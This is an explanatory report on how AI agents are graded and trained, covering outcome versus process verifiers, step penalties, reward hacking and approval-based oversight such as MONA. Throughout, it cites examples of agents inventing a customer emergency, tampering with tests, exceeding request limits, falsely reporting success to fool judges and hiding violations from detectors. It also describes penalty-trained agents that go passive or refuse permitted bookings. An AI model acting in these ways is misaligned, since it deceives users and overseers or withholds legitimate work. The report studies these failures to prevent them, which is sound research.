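The hand check revealed faults in the benchmark as well. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wants to cancel a ticket that the rules do not allow her to cancel or change. A GPT-5 agent refused both requests and offered her a new booking, which the rules permit. She accepted in the same message that ended the simulation, so the agent had no turn left in which to book. It received full reward because the database had not changed. With one more turn, it would have made a permitted booking and scored 0.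 The judge nevertheless blamed the agent for not making the booking. (The agent had committed a real violation earlier, when it transferred the customer to a human after she had refused a transfer.)

A Mistral agent attempted the same task, invented a flight, and agreed to the forbidden cancellation. It also received full reward, because the conversation ended before the agent could cancel anything. The outcome test therefore gave the same grade to a correct refusal and an improper promise.

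### Which violations to count

The share of corrupt successes depends on which rules the grader applies. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses a language model to check each run against them. In one run, an airline agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings and earned full reward, but AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100. The agent had sent text and a tool call in the same message four times, which its instructions forbade. It had also broken a rule against subjective comments by remarking that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense". AgentPex also flagged the agent for not looking up the bookings again after cancelling them. That step came from a plan AgentPex had predicted, so omitting it was at most careless.

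None of this misled the customer. Fan and colleagues, whose human-labelled steps appeared at the start of the report, instruct model graders to accept text alongside a tool call. Graders can therefore differ on whether the same message is a violation, so a percentage of corrupt successes is hard to interpret without the list of rules the grader used.

A program can detect some unsound steps without a model's judgement. In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) replay an agent's tool calls in order and check whether each one could run. The tool must exist, the arguments must fit it, its preconditions must hold, and any value the call refers to must be available. They tested agents on 200 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark of multi-step function calls. An agent based on GPT-5.4 that followed an unchecked plan completed 94 per cent of the tasks, but only 47 per cent of its runs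 contained only executable calls, so at least half of its successful runs included a call that could not run. When a second model checked the plan before the agent started, the share of fully executable runs rose to 94 per cent.

The test covers only part of what makes a step legitimate, because a rejected call often does no harm and a call that the software accepts may still be forbidden, like the invented emergency in the ticket example. But the test's rules are fixed, so the gap it measures between success and soundness does not depend on a judge's opinion.

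Fixed sets of tasks may also miss violations that other conversations would provoke. *PROBE* (2026) presents an auditing method that searches for such conversations, including ones where the agent breaks a rule but otherwise completes the task.

### Sound steps in failed runs

Fan and colleagues' labels also cover the opposite disagreement, in which sound steps end in failure. The trajectories come from five models that each attempted 200 tasks. The tasks involve answering questions that require several facts from Wikipedia (HotpotQA), researching on the web (GAIA), calling functions (BFCL), and providing customer service (τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench). Two experts independently labelled each step, agreed on 89.1 per cent of the steps, and settled the rest by discussion.

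| Tasks | Correct steps in failed runs | Neutral steps in failed runs | Incorrect steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 9.9% | 14.0% |
| GAIA | 27.1% | 10.2% | 12.4% |
| BFCL | 64.3% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| τ²-bench | 47.3% | 4.7% | 8.0% |

A step is correct, or +1, if it is factually right and clearly advances the task. It is incorrect, or −1, if it is wrong or harmful. The neutral label, 0, is for reasonable steps that achieve little. For example, an agent that opens a valid web address and receives a "page not found" error gets a 0, because it could not have predicted the error. The neutral label lets agents explore without a penalty. It is the hardest of the three for model graders to assign, partly because a search's usefulness may only become clear later.

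The percentages depend heavily on the rule that steps relying on a mistake also count as incorrect. Suppose an agent misreads a booking code in step 4 of a ten-step run, uses the wrong code in steps 5 to 8, and then handles a separate request properly. Under this rule, steps 4 to 8 are incorrect, so half the run is correct. If the experts judged each step by itself, they might mark only step 4 incorrect, which would make 90 per cent of the run correct.

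Fan and colleagues do not report how the human labels would change without the rule. The rule may explain part of the difference between the task sets. On HotpotQA and GAIA, many agents made their first error in the first step, so most of the run could inherit it. On τ²-bench, the first error tended to come later and was often a policy violation.

Model graders had to choose the best of eight attempts at GAIA tasks, with and without the rule. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking chose a correct attempt 64.2 per cent of the time with the rule, compared with 50.9 per cent when it judged each step independently. Gemini-3-Flash also did worse without the rule, while DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning did slightly better. The rule thus seems to help a grader identify successful runs if it can trace the effects of a mistake, but this is not evidence that the steps after the mistake were improper in themselves.

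A high share of correct steps doesn't always mean an agent is good either. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it often gave up early on hard tasks and so had fewer chances to make more errors. For this reason, Fan and colleagues also measure whether a grader can find the first error. The best grader they tested, Gemini-3-Flash with extended reasoning, matched the human label on 81.6 per cent of steps but correctly identified the first error, or its absence, in only 65.8 per cent of runs.

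### What the label "correct" combines

Fan and colleagues' three labels combine progress with rule-following. A step earns +1 only if it advances the task, and it can earn −1 by breaking a rule or by repeating a failed action without a new approach. In the ticket example, the identity check would get +1 and the invented emergency −1, even though the lie brings the cancellation closer. The truthful referral could get +1 from a grader who considers it the right way to end the conversation, or 0 from one who sees no progress towards the customer's request. An agent that kept repeating a failed search would get −1 without having deceived anyone or exceeded its permissions.

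In failed customer-service runs, 47.3 per cent of steps were labelled correct. The share of legitimate steps is probably higher, because most neutral steps are legitimate and some incorrect ones are merely unproductive. A developer who wants to train on these labels also cannot tell from a −1 whether the agent wasted time or did something forbidden. Separate labels for progress and permission would avoid this ambiguity.

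*ToolPRMBench* simplifies the task. In each of its 984 test cases, a grader sees the history of a run and chooses between a correct next action and a plausible but incorrect one. In one case, the user wants to copy some files to a backup folder, but the copy command works only on files in the current folder. The correct action changes folder first, while the incorrect one gives the command a longer file path. Skill in checking mathematics does not help a grader here, because it has to know how the tool works. Three graders built for mathematics, including the one from Math-Shepherd, scored between 50.8 and 52.8 per cent, where guessing would score 50. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general language model, scored 75.1 per cent, and a small model trained on part of the benchmark's data scored 78.6.

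Some of the incorrect actions in *ToolPRMBench* are single-step departures from a reference solution, and others are the first mistakes in complete runs that failed. Several language models then check that the correct action is better than the incorrect one. Neither method is designed to find improper actions that lead to success, so a grader could score well on the benchmark and still prefer the invented emergency to the identity check.

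### Separating the agent's conduct from its circumstances

Microsoft's Universal Verifier gives each run one score for how the agent worked and another for whether the user got what they wanted. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, developed it for agents that operate websites through the screen. A language model first writes a list of criteria based on the task alone. In earlier versions, the model wrote and scored the criteria at the same time and tended to choose ones that suited what the agent had done. The verifier then compares the agent's actions and claims with the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and awards points. The process score is

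points earned ÷ points available

over all the criteria that apply. The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done, and 0 otherwise.

The process score penalises failures the agent could have avoided, such as choosing the wrong product, inventing information or giving up after one attempt. It does not penalise failures outside the agent's control, such as a sold-out product, a closed business or a website that blocks automated visitors. The outcome score counts both kinds as failures, because the user's task was not completed in either case.

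Unlike Fan and colleagues, Rosset and colleagues do not let one error lower the score of later work. In their example, a user asks for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands has the longest surname. The agent loses points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but keeps the points for correctly reporting Timberlake's net worth. This is closer to a legitimacy score, since it grades each step by what was reasonable given the information the agent had at that point.

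The verifier checks for unrequested side effects in a separate pass, because nobody can list them all in advance. One agent was asked only to compare the delivery terms for a car part at two shops, but it also put the part in the shopping basket. Such a side effect almost always makes the outcome a failure, even if the agent did everything the user asked for. It also lowers the process score, by an amount that depends on how serious it is.

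### An agent stopped by a login wall

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest kettle in an online shop and put it in the basket. This invented example follows the verifier's rules. Searching the shop is worth three points, identifying the cheapest kettle four, and adding it to the basket three. The agent finds the right kettle, but the shop then requires a login that the user has not supplied.

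| What the agent does next | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the login wall and stops | 10/10 | Failure |
| Claims that the kettle is in the basket | Lower, because the claim is false | Failure |
| Uses the shop's guest basket | 10/10 | Success |
| Opens an account in the user's name and adds the kettle | Lower, because of the side effect | Almost certainly failure |

Suppose a developer scores the steps by expected success and counts any run that ends with the kettle in the basket as a success. If the shop has no guest basket and the completer never opens accounts, every completion fails. All steps have an action value of 0 and an advantage of 0, so a careful search, a careless search and an honest report get the same score. If the completer sometimes opens an account, the steps that lead to the account gain value, while the honest report's action value stays at 0. The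 report is in the same position as the truthful referral in the ticket example.

The process score avoids this problem, but it measures competence as well as legitimacy, so an agent that gives up too early loses points even if it was honest and broke no rule. Because the points are added together, good work can also outweigh a violation. If the verifier added a two-point criterion for the unwanted account and the agent earned neither point, its score would be 10/12, or 0.83. Rosset and colleagues would still count that as a success, since their threshold is 0.8. A developer who wants violations to disqualify an agent has to check for them separately, as the formula for corrupt success does.

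On three sets of web tasks, each attempted by two agents, the success rate was 8 to 24 percentage points lower when runs were graded by outcome than by process. The gap was largest for GPT-5 on WebTailBench, one of the three sets, where 63.5 per cent of runs succeeded by process and 39.9 per cent by outcome. Blocked websites explain only part of the gap, since an agent can also choose the wrong product at the end and still earn most of the process points.

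### How well graders agree with people

Rosset and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance, so κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On 140 runs labelled by Microsoft's annotators, the verifier's κ was 0.64 for outcomes and 0.59 for process. It accepted 1 per cent of the runs that the annotators considered failures, while two older verifiers accepted 45 and 22 per cent.

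Outside annotators labelled another 106 runs, and their agreement with the verifier (κ) was 0.58 for outcomes and 0.43 for process. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This conclusion holds up better for process, where κ was 0.43 before the annotators saw the verifier's verdict and 0.36 to 0.45 between annotators. For outcomes, the 0.58 uses labels the annotators gave after reading the verdict. Before that, κ was only 0.39, whereas two annotators working without the verdict reached 0.57 with each other.

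The annotators changed 34 outcome labels after reading the verifier's verdict, 31 of them from success to failure in agreement with the verifier. Some changes were clearly corrections. For example, one annotator had accepted a run in which the agent found the maps the user wanted but never gave the user the list. In other cases the annotators may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the experiment can't distinguish corrections from deference.

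*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-use agents. It discarded runs with severe technical problems, such as persistent blocking by a website, so that a failure would reflect on the agent. It also counted a correct answer as a failure if the agent had not obtained or verified it through the computer, which makes a rule about conduct part of the outcome. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the human verdict on 89.7 per cent of all runs but only 69.7 per cent of a harder subset, which consisted mostly of failures that looked like successes.

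In two thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an incomplete task as complete. Their accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average when Sun and colleagues removed the agent's written reasoning and actions, but hardly changed when they varied the number of screenshots. The judges therefore relied heavily on the agent's own account, so an agent that falsely reports success could fool them.

The judges were even worse at grading how the agent had worked. For successful runs, they also rated how well the actions matched the user's intent. Human annotators had graded this match as either partial or full. The best judge, GPT-5.5, averaged 58.7 per cent across the two grades, compared with 50 per cent for giving every run the same grade. Most judges gave the top rating to almost every run.

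## Training agents with step penalties and outcome rewards

A judge that gives almost every run the top rating for conduct can't teach an agent to behave better. Researchers who train agents on conduct have therefore relied mostly on rules that a program can check, combined with a reward for the outcome.

### What an outcome reward teaches

In GRPO, a widely used training method, the agent attempts the same task several times, and each run gets a score relative to the others:

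score of run i = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

Training then makes the actions in above-average runs more likely and those in below-average runs less likely. Suppose the agent attempts the ticket task eight times. It invents an emergency in four runs and gets the ticket cancelled every time. In the other four it checks the ticket, and two succeed. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores +0.58 and each failure −1.73. The lying runs average +0.58 and the honest ones −0.58, so training makes the agent lie more.

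Some violations make no difference to the outcome. If an agent is equally likely to settle a billing dispute whether or not it phones outside business hours, runs with those calls score the same on average as runs without them, so training neither encourages nor discourages the calls. When every run in a group succeeds or every run fails, all scores are zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports that training with outcome-only rewards reached this point within a few steps.

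*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained language models on small grid games with a visible reward and a hidden measure of safety. After training, the models showed a gap between reward and safety that was absent before training.

### Penalising the path

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) adds a penalty for specific bad actions. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that make phone calls and handle customer service for their users, so the company has an interest in the result.

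Before each action takes effect, a rule engine checks the current state and the proposed action. If the action breaks a rule, such as changing a file without reading it first, the engine attaches a penalty of −λ to the words that produced the action. If the action meets an outstanding requirement, the engine attaches a credit of +β. Li and Shi normalise these step rewards and the outcome reward separately before adding them, so that rare penalties still influence training.

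Their variance formula shows when a step signal can teach anything. If a run's reward is R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome and Φ the step signal, then within a group of runs

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

Suppose four attempts at a software repair all fail, but in two of them the agent tampers with the tests and gets Φ = −1. Var(O) and the covariance are 0, but Var(Φ) is 0.25, so the agent can still learn from this group not to tamper. If all four runs had tampered, Var(Φ) would also be 0, so the agent can learn from the penalty only if some runs avoid the violation.

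The covariance matters when a violation helps. If the runs that break the rule are exactly the runs that succeed, with O = 1 and Φ = −1, the formula reduces to

Var(R) = (1 − β)² Var(O)

Training on the group still reinforces the violation if the penalty weight β is below 1, and reinforces compliance if β is above 1. At exactly 1, the penalty cancels the reward, so the group provides no training signal.

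Li and Shi tested the method on TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a real shell. The rule engine penalised destructive commands, such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. The results are averages over five training runs of a four-billion-parameter model.

| | Outcome reward and penalty | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.097 | 0.122 |
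| Violations per episode | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Productive actions per episode | about 13 | about 4 |

The penalised agent did less damage and completed no fewer tasks. But both agents failed about nine tasks in ten, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a capable agent would keep its success rate under the same penalty. Li and Shi also built simpler administration and customer-service tasks. On these, outcome-trained agents broke rules in nearly every episode, while agents trained with the full method kept a high success rate and broke almost no rules. Li and Shi did not test the method on live phone calls, their intended use.

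An agent also can't earn credit for an action it never tries. In one task, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file; otherwise the write silently failed. Every method that relied on rewards alone ended with no successes. Adding a single demonstration of the right procedure to training raised the success rate on new instances to 100%.

### How large the penalty must be

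In the ticket example, the action value Q is 0.875 after the invented emergency (B) and 0.5 after the identity check (A), a difference of 0.375. Suppose a checker catches a share d of the lies and subtracts λ each time, and the agent does nothing after the identity check that incurs a penalty. Checking is then the better choice when

0.5 > 0.875 − dλ, or λ > 0.375 / d

The penalty must exceed 0.375 if the checker catches every lie, 0.5 if it catches 75 per cent, and 1.5 if it catches 25 per cent. False alarms raise the threshold. If the checker catches a share d of lies and also penalises a share f of honest checks, the threshold is 0.375/(d − f), so with 75 per cent of lies caught and 10 per cent false alarms the penalty must exceed 0.58. If the checker penalises honest steps as often as lies, no penalty can make honesty the better choice.

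These thresholds apply only to the agent's first move. Suppose the agent checks the ticket, finds that it does not qualify, and could still lie with a 0.875 chance of success. Its honest alternative is now the referral, which cannot succeed. If the checker catches 75 per cent of lies, the penalty must exceed 0.875 / 0.75, or about 1.17, to make the referral better than lying. An agent trained with a penalty of 0.6 would learn to check first and then lie about every ticket that failed the check.

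The designer therefore has to base the penalty on the situation where lying gains the most, unless training ignores everything that happens after each step. The designer can also count a correct referral as a success, so that the agent no longer has to choose between honesty and reward. Anthropic has taken a similar approach since its models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests, and has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour. It says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

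### Teaching a limit that can change

Shen built training tasks in which the agent can always finish honestly but can earn more by breaking a stated rule. In the API task, the agent completes jobs through local computation and requests to an outside service. A rule limits the number of requests, but the software accepts more, and the extra requests get work done. For each task, a program confirms that one permitted solution meets the goal and that one forbidden solution earns more than any permitted one could. The difference can be small, as in a billing workflow where the best permitted run earns 0.87 and a known forbidden run earns 0.91.

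Shen trained two versions of a four-billion-parameter model, one on the task reward alone and the other on the task reward minus 1 for any run containing a violation. Both versions had the rules in their instructions. Shen then gave each version the same jobs under a restricted and an expanded allowance, with 48 attempts for each.

| API task | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward and penalty |
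|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted: runs with a violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Restricted: violations that earned more than any permitted run | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Restricted: tasks completed without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Restricted: work done (share of maximum) | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Expanded: runs that used the extra allowance lawfully | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Expanded: work done (share of maximum) | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

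Under the restricted allowance, the agent trained on task reward alone did more work because it took resources it was not allowed to use. When the allowance was expanded, the penalised agent used the extra allowance in almost every run, which shows that it had not merely learned to make few requests. In one pair of tasks, its requests rose from 9 to 17 and the share of work it completed rose from 71 to 100 per cent.

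The reward in the API task measures real work accurately, so measuring outcomes better would not have prevented the violations. In the workflow where an agent must publish evidence for its revised work, the reward depends on the published report. Training on that reward raised the reported score almost to its maximum, while real repair work under expanded authorization fell from 0.926 to 0.208.

Adding training tasks that do not reward violations delays violations but does not prevent them. When a quarter of the training tasks rewarded violations, 18.8 per cent of restricted API runs contained a profitable violation, compared with 81.3 per cent when all the tasks did. After further training on the one-quarter mixture, the 18.8 per cent rose to 97.9 per cent.

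The penalty also worked less well on an agent that had already learned to break the rules. When Shen continued training such an agent with the penalty, 34 of 48 restricted API runs still contained a violation, compared with 44 without it. Developers should therefore use the penalty from the start of training.

Some of the restraint carried over to new kinds of task. On release workflows whose evidence requirements changed partway through, the penalised agent completed 89.1 per cent of restricted runs without a violation, compared with 53.1 per cent for the agent trained on task reward alone and 67.2 per cent for the untrained model. The penalised agent managed only 56.3 per cent when permission to use an outside vendor also changed during the task. Shen did not test whether larger models respond similarly.

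### Adding progress and subtracting errors

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, reward progress at each step as well as charging for errors. Their agents work through a series of images and must save what they find, because each image disappears when the next one arrives. A program divides the task into subgoals and checks the saved evidence for each. The reward for step t is

rₜ = Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁ − eₜ / |V|

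where Φ is roughly the share of subgoals completed with valid evidence, |V| is the number of subgoals, and eₜ is 1 if the step contains an error. Invalid actions, failed tool calls, and wrong or unsupported answers all count as errors. The progress terms telescope, as in potential-based shaping, so an agent that loses a piece of evidence and recovers it gains nothing.

With a seven-billion-parameter model, this method raised the share of tasks completed with all the required evidence from 48.5 per cent, when only the final answer counted, to 60.0 per cent. Part of the gain came from updating selected actions separately instead of giving a whole run one score. That change alone raised the share to 53.5 per cent, and the progress reward alone raised it to 54.0 per cent.

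This reward measures progress and errors on the same scale, so progress can offset errors. On a task with ten subgoals, an agent that completes all ten with three errors earns 0.7, as does one that completes seven with none. Completing more subgoals can reasonably make up for a failed tool call, but not for an unauthorised payment. The method also relies on a program that is given the correct evidence in advance. Li and Shi argue that software can usually detect bad actions more easily than progress. In 156 software repair attempts where partial progress was possible in principle, their 30-billion-parameter agent never got an additional test to pass.

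### Subtracting, voiding and limiting

A designer can penalise violations by subtracting a fixed amount from the reward, by voiding the reward of any run that contains one, or by maximising success subject to a limit on how often violations occur. The table compares subtraction and voiding in the ticket example, using a checker that catches 75 per cent of lies, whether or not the lies succeed.

| Average reward | Lie at once | Check the ticket | Lie after a failed check | Refer after a failed check |
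|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.6 | 0.425 | 0.5 | 0.425 | 0 |
| Subtract 1.2 | −0.025 | 0.5 | −0.025 | 0 |
| Void the reward | 0.219 | 0.5 | 0.219 | 0 |

Voiding a run's reward makes checking the best first move, but it can't make an honest failure score higher than a lie, because an agent caught lying and an agent that refers the customer both earn 0. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) adds that once a run's reward is void, a further violation carries no extra penalty. It also opposes subtracting penalties from the reward, and proposes first choosing the actions with the fewest expected violations and then ranking only those by reward. Subtracting a very large penalty has nearly the same effect as this ranking. *ToolRLA* (2026) subtracts 10, so an otherwise perfect run with a violation scores about −7, below every compliant run.

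The third option, a limit, turns the task into a constrained Markov decision process, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. If J_R(π) is the average reward of policy π and J_C(π) its rate of violations, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the limit. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, solve it by training the agent on

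J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

and adjusting λ as training goes on. The penalty rises while violations exceed the limit and falls once they drop below it, so the designer chooses a tolerable rate of violations instead of guessing the size of the penalty.

In the ticket example, suppose the agent can only lie immediately or check, and the designer allows one detected lie per hundred runs. Each lie that replaces a check raises success by 0.375, so the best policy uses the whole allowance. Because the checker misses a quarter of lies, the agent can lie in about 1.3 per cent of runs before reaching that limit. The penalty for a detected lie settles at 0.5, where lying and checking are equally good.

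Girgis and colleagues compared the three methods on a driving simulator, which gives a scene a score of zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, drives the wrong way or ignores a traffic light. The model scored 0.651 before reinforcement learning. Voiding, which trains directly on this score, lowered it to 0.612. Fixed weights gave between 0.445 and 0.623, and training with limits gave 0.774. Girgis and colleagues attribute voiding's worse result than limits, even on the score it trained on, to a lost learning signal, since a run with one violation scores no better than a run with several. However, the safer model trained with limits made less progress along the route, scoring 0.796 for progress compared with 0.944 for voiding.

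A limit is a target that training may miss. Girgis and colleagues asked for 99 per cent of runs to stay on the road and got 92.8 per cent on the hard test scenes. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a medical agent trained with the same method referred patients more reliably than one trained with ordinary GRPO but still missed 82.1 per cent of the required referrals. A limit on the average also does not constrain any particular run. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects to adjusting λ for a different reason. The method's guarantees hold only on average, and the policy's parameters cannot be averaged in a large model. The paper favours a fixed penalty, which also enforces safety only in expectation, not in each response.

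The limit also depends on accurate measurement of harm. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) found that when an off-the-shelf scorer misjudged the level of harm, the scorer's bias, rather than the limit, determined the penalty. After this fault and a related one in how training combined the signals were corrected, the rate of harmful responses on new tests was 4.8 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent under standard training.

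### Rules that a program cannot check

Li and Shi's method enforces only what the rule engine can recognise, and an agent may learn that nothing else matters. In their experiments on τ-bench's airline tasks, rules drawn from the airline's policy, such as requiring the agent to look up a booking before changing it, did no harm but never beat the outcome reward on average. The remaining difficulty was working out which permitted change the customer wanted, and a rule specifying that would effectively give the agent the answer.

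Many rules about honesty and permission are easier to check than that, because they depend on where information came from. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) uses a program that keeps what the user said separate from what the agent's tools returned. The program blocks a payment if neither the user nor the account history names the recipient. A similar program could catch the invented emergency by checking whether the customer had mentioned one.

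Yu trained an eight-billion-parameter model with this checker's verdicts on tasks where attackers had hidden instructions in the data the agent read. At first, 37.2 per cent of runs contained a violation. Training on successful runs alone reduced this to 30.8 per cent. Keeping only the compliant successes reduced it to 28.8 per cent, which suggests that an agent learns little about a rule from seeing only runs that comply with it. Also showing the model runs with violations as examples to avoid reduced the rate to 10.3 per cent. When the examples to avoid were failures without violations, the rate was 31.9 per cent.

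Written rules can also forbid too much. Of 71 successful training runs that Yu's checker rejected, 26 were rejected only for actions the user had requested. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes how to turn written policies into such checkers, found that blocking forbidden actions lowered success on legitimate tasks by up to 76 percentage points when the legitimate work looked the same as an attack. Yu recommends first replaying the untrained agent's runs through the checker to see whether it rejects any action that a task requires.

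When a rule isn't written down, a language model usually judges whether the agent broke it, but these judges are weak at assessing unrequested side effects. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) reports that the judge that found the most in one benchmark correctly identified the type of mistake in only 24.1 per cent of runs with a bad side effect. Penalties are therefore better suited to enforcing clear prohibitions than to teaching general good conduct.

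### Graders that reward the wrong thing

An agent in training will also find its grader's mistakes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) notes that language-model judges have accepted a single opening bracket, or an unsupported claim to be right, as a correct answer. Training reinforces such a trick only if the agent tries it and the judge rewards it. Testing a judge in advance shows which tricks it would accept, but not which ones the agent will try.

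Li and Shi compared their rule engine with a critic, a copy of the agent's own model that judged each step. The critic caught every violation but had a false-alarm rate of about 6 per cent. Agents trained with the critic averaged 0.94 violations per episode and completed no tasks, while those trained with the rules averaged 0.38 violations and had a success rate of 0.33. The difference in violations is the better evidence because the success rates varied so much between the three training runs.

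Fixed rules are harder to fool, but they enforce only their exact conditions. The agent that split a $2,000 payment into two permitted transfers would pass a rule that checks each transfer separately. A more general worry is what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes the grader rewards instead of what the designers intended. Training against a detector can teach an agent to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

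### Agents that stop acting

An agent's surest way to avoid step penalties is to do nothing. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, with a penalty for each failed command and no reward for finishing. In all three training runs, success fell to almost zero because the agent stopped attempting the proofs. Adding credit for progress fixed this in only one run in three. *AgentLTL* (2026) describes the same problem with rewards for compliance, which an agent could maximise by producing an almost empty record.

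An outcome reward gives the agent a reason to keep working, as it did on TerminalBench. But a penalty alone does not always cause a collapse. When Chen, Qin and colleagues removed the progress reward from a three-billion-parameter agent and kept only the penalty for errors, it still completed 23.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 25.8 per cent with both. Their training kept the agent close to a model already familiar with the tasks, which may explain why the result differed from that of the Lean experiment.

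Passivity can be limited to some tasks and easy to miss in the success rate. On Yu's travel tasks that required the agent to make a change, success fell from 64.3 per cent to 0, although average success on such tasks across all three areas hardly changed. On τ²-bench's airline tasks, one agent trained to avoid violations made no changes in 60 conversations and still passed 31.7 per cent of them, because an agent can pass some of these tasks by leaving the database unchanged.

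Training data that shows the same action in both permitted and forbidden situations can help an agent learn when the action is allowed instead of avoiding the tool. Yu tested agents in 41 pairs of such situations. Before training, the eight-billion-parameter agent carried out 56.1 per cent of the forbidden actions and 19.5 per cent of the permitted ones. After training, it carried out none of the forbidden actions and 24.4 per cent of the permitted ones. It had learned the difference for payments and emails, but it refused to book hotels or create calendar events even when allowed. The training runs had contained 25 legitimate uses of the calendar, so including permitted examples does not always prevent an agent from avoiding a tool. A developer can detect this by measuring how often the agent uses each tool when the task requires it and the rules allow it.

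## Approval-based oversight and the overseer's forecast

Penalties depend on a checker that can recognise a violation, and a capable agent may find harmful strategies that no checker recognises. Some researchers therefore propose training agents on approval, an overseer's rating of each action. The agent then gains nothing from a strategy unless the overseer can see why it is good.

### Acting on the overseer's judgement

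In 2014 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an "approval-directed" agent, Arthur, with a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimated rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate every action, because Arthur can learn to predict his ratings from examples.

A goal-directed chess program plays the move most likely to win, even if no human understands it. Arthur, the agent, plays the move that Hugh, his overseer, would consider best, so he will play a brilliant move only if he can find it and Hugh would recognise it. Researchers also call such agents act-based, because they follow the overseer's judgment of the current act instead of pursuing a long-term goal.

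Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will work carelessly, and Hugh will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error, since a correction would stop it from reaching that goal. Christiano also suggested starting with simple agents and simple overseers and making both more capable together.

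Hugh still has to think about consequences when he rates an action. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur believes that a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. Hugh's ratings must also reflect how bad a collapse would be. If he rates the detour at 0.995 in either case, and driving across at 1 if the bridge will hold and 0 if it will collapse, the detour has the higher expected rating, 0.995 compared with 0.99.

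Ought applied a similar idea to whole systems in 2022. It proposed dividing long tasks into pieces that people understand and supervising each piece directly. Developers could train an AI business adviser on the returns from past decisions, so that it learns what looks good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor beforehand, and give the supervisor AI tools for examining each one. A mixed system would imitate the supervisor but use predicted returns to choose between options that look about equally good.

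Ought argued that this approach suits tasks whose results arrive too late to train on, such as forecasts of a vaccine's long-term effects. It also prevents a system from gaming an outcome measure, because the training doesn't use one. But Ought expected strong pressure to train complete systems on their final results, because doing so almost always improves any single measure of performance. The parts of a system trained this way may stop doing what their designers intended.

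### How MONA changes what the agent maximises

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) formalized and tested these ideas in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to earn a high total reward, such as writing an easy test so that it can pass the test later. It does not target single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action, such as flattering a user for a good rating, earns a high reward.

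In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses the action aᵢ in state sᵢ that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …]

The first term is the immediate reward, and the rest is the expected reward from later steps. An action with no immediate reward can still be the best choice because of the later rewards it makes possible. Reinforcement learning gets much of its power from this, and it is also how an agent learns to prepare a hack several steps ahead.

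A myopic agent maximises only r(sᵢ, aᵢ), which is the same as setting γ to 0. It has no reason to prepare a hack, but it also has no reason to look up a customer's booking, since the lookup earns nothing by itself. MONA therefore adds approval to the immediate reward:

r_MONA(sᵢ, aᵢ) = rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent maximises this sum for the current step alone. In a shorter post on the method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025), also in *MONA*, describe the change as keeping foresight in the reward while removing it from the optimisation.

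The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. This excludes Monte Carlo labels like those of Math-Shepherd. The overseer can otherwise investigate the action as thoroughly as it likes, for example by asking the agent to explain it, consulting another model, or commissioning a research project on its likely consequences.

### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the difference using a causal influence diagram, a chart in which arrows run from each action, state or reward to whatever it affects. They build on an earlier result that an agent has an incentive to control something exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's action, through that thing, to a reward the agent is maximising.

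In ordinary training, such paths extend to the end of the task:

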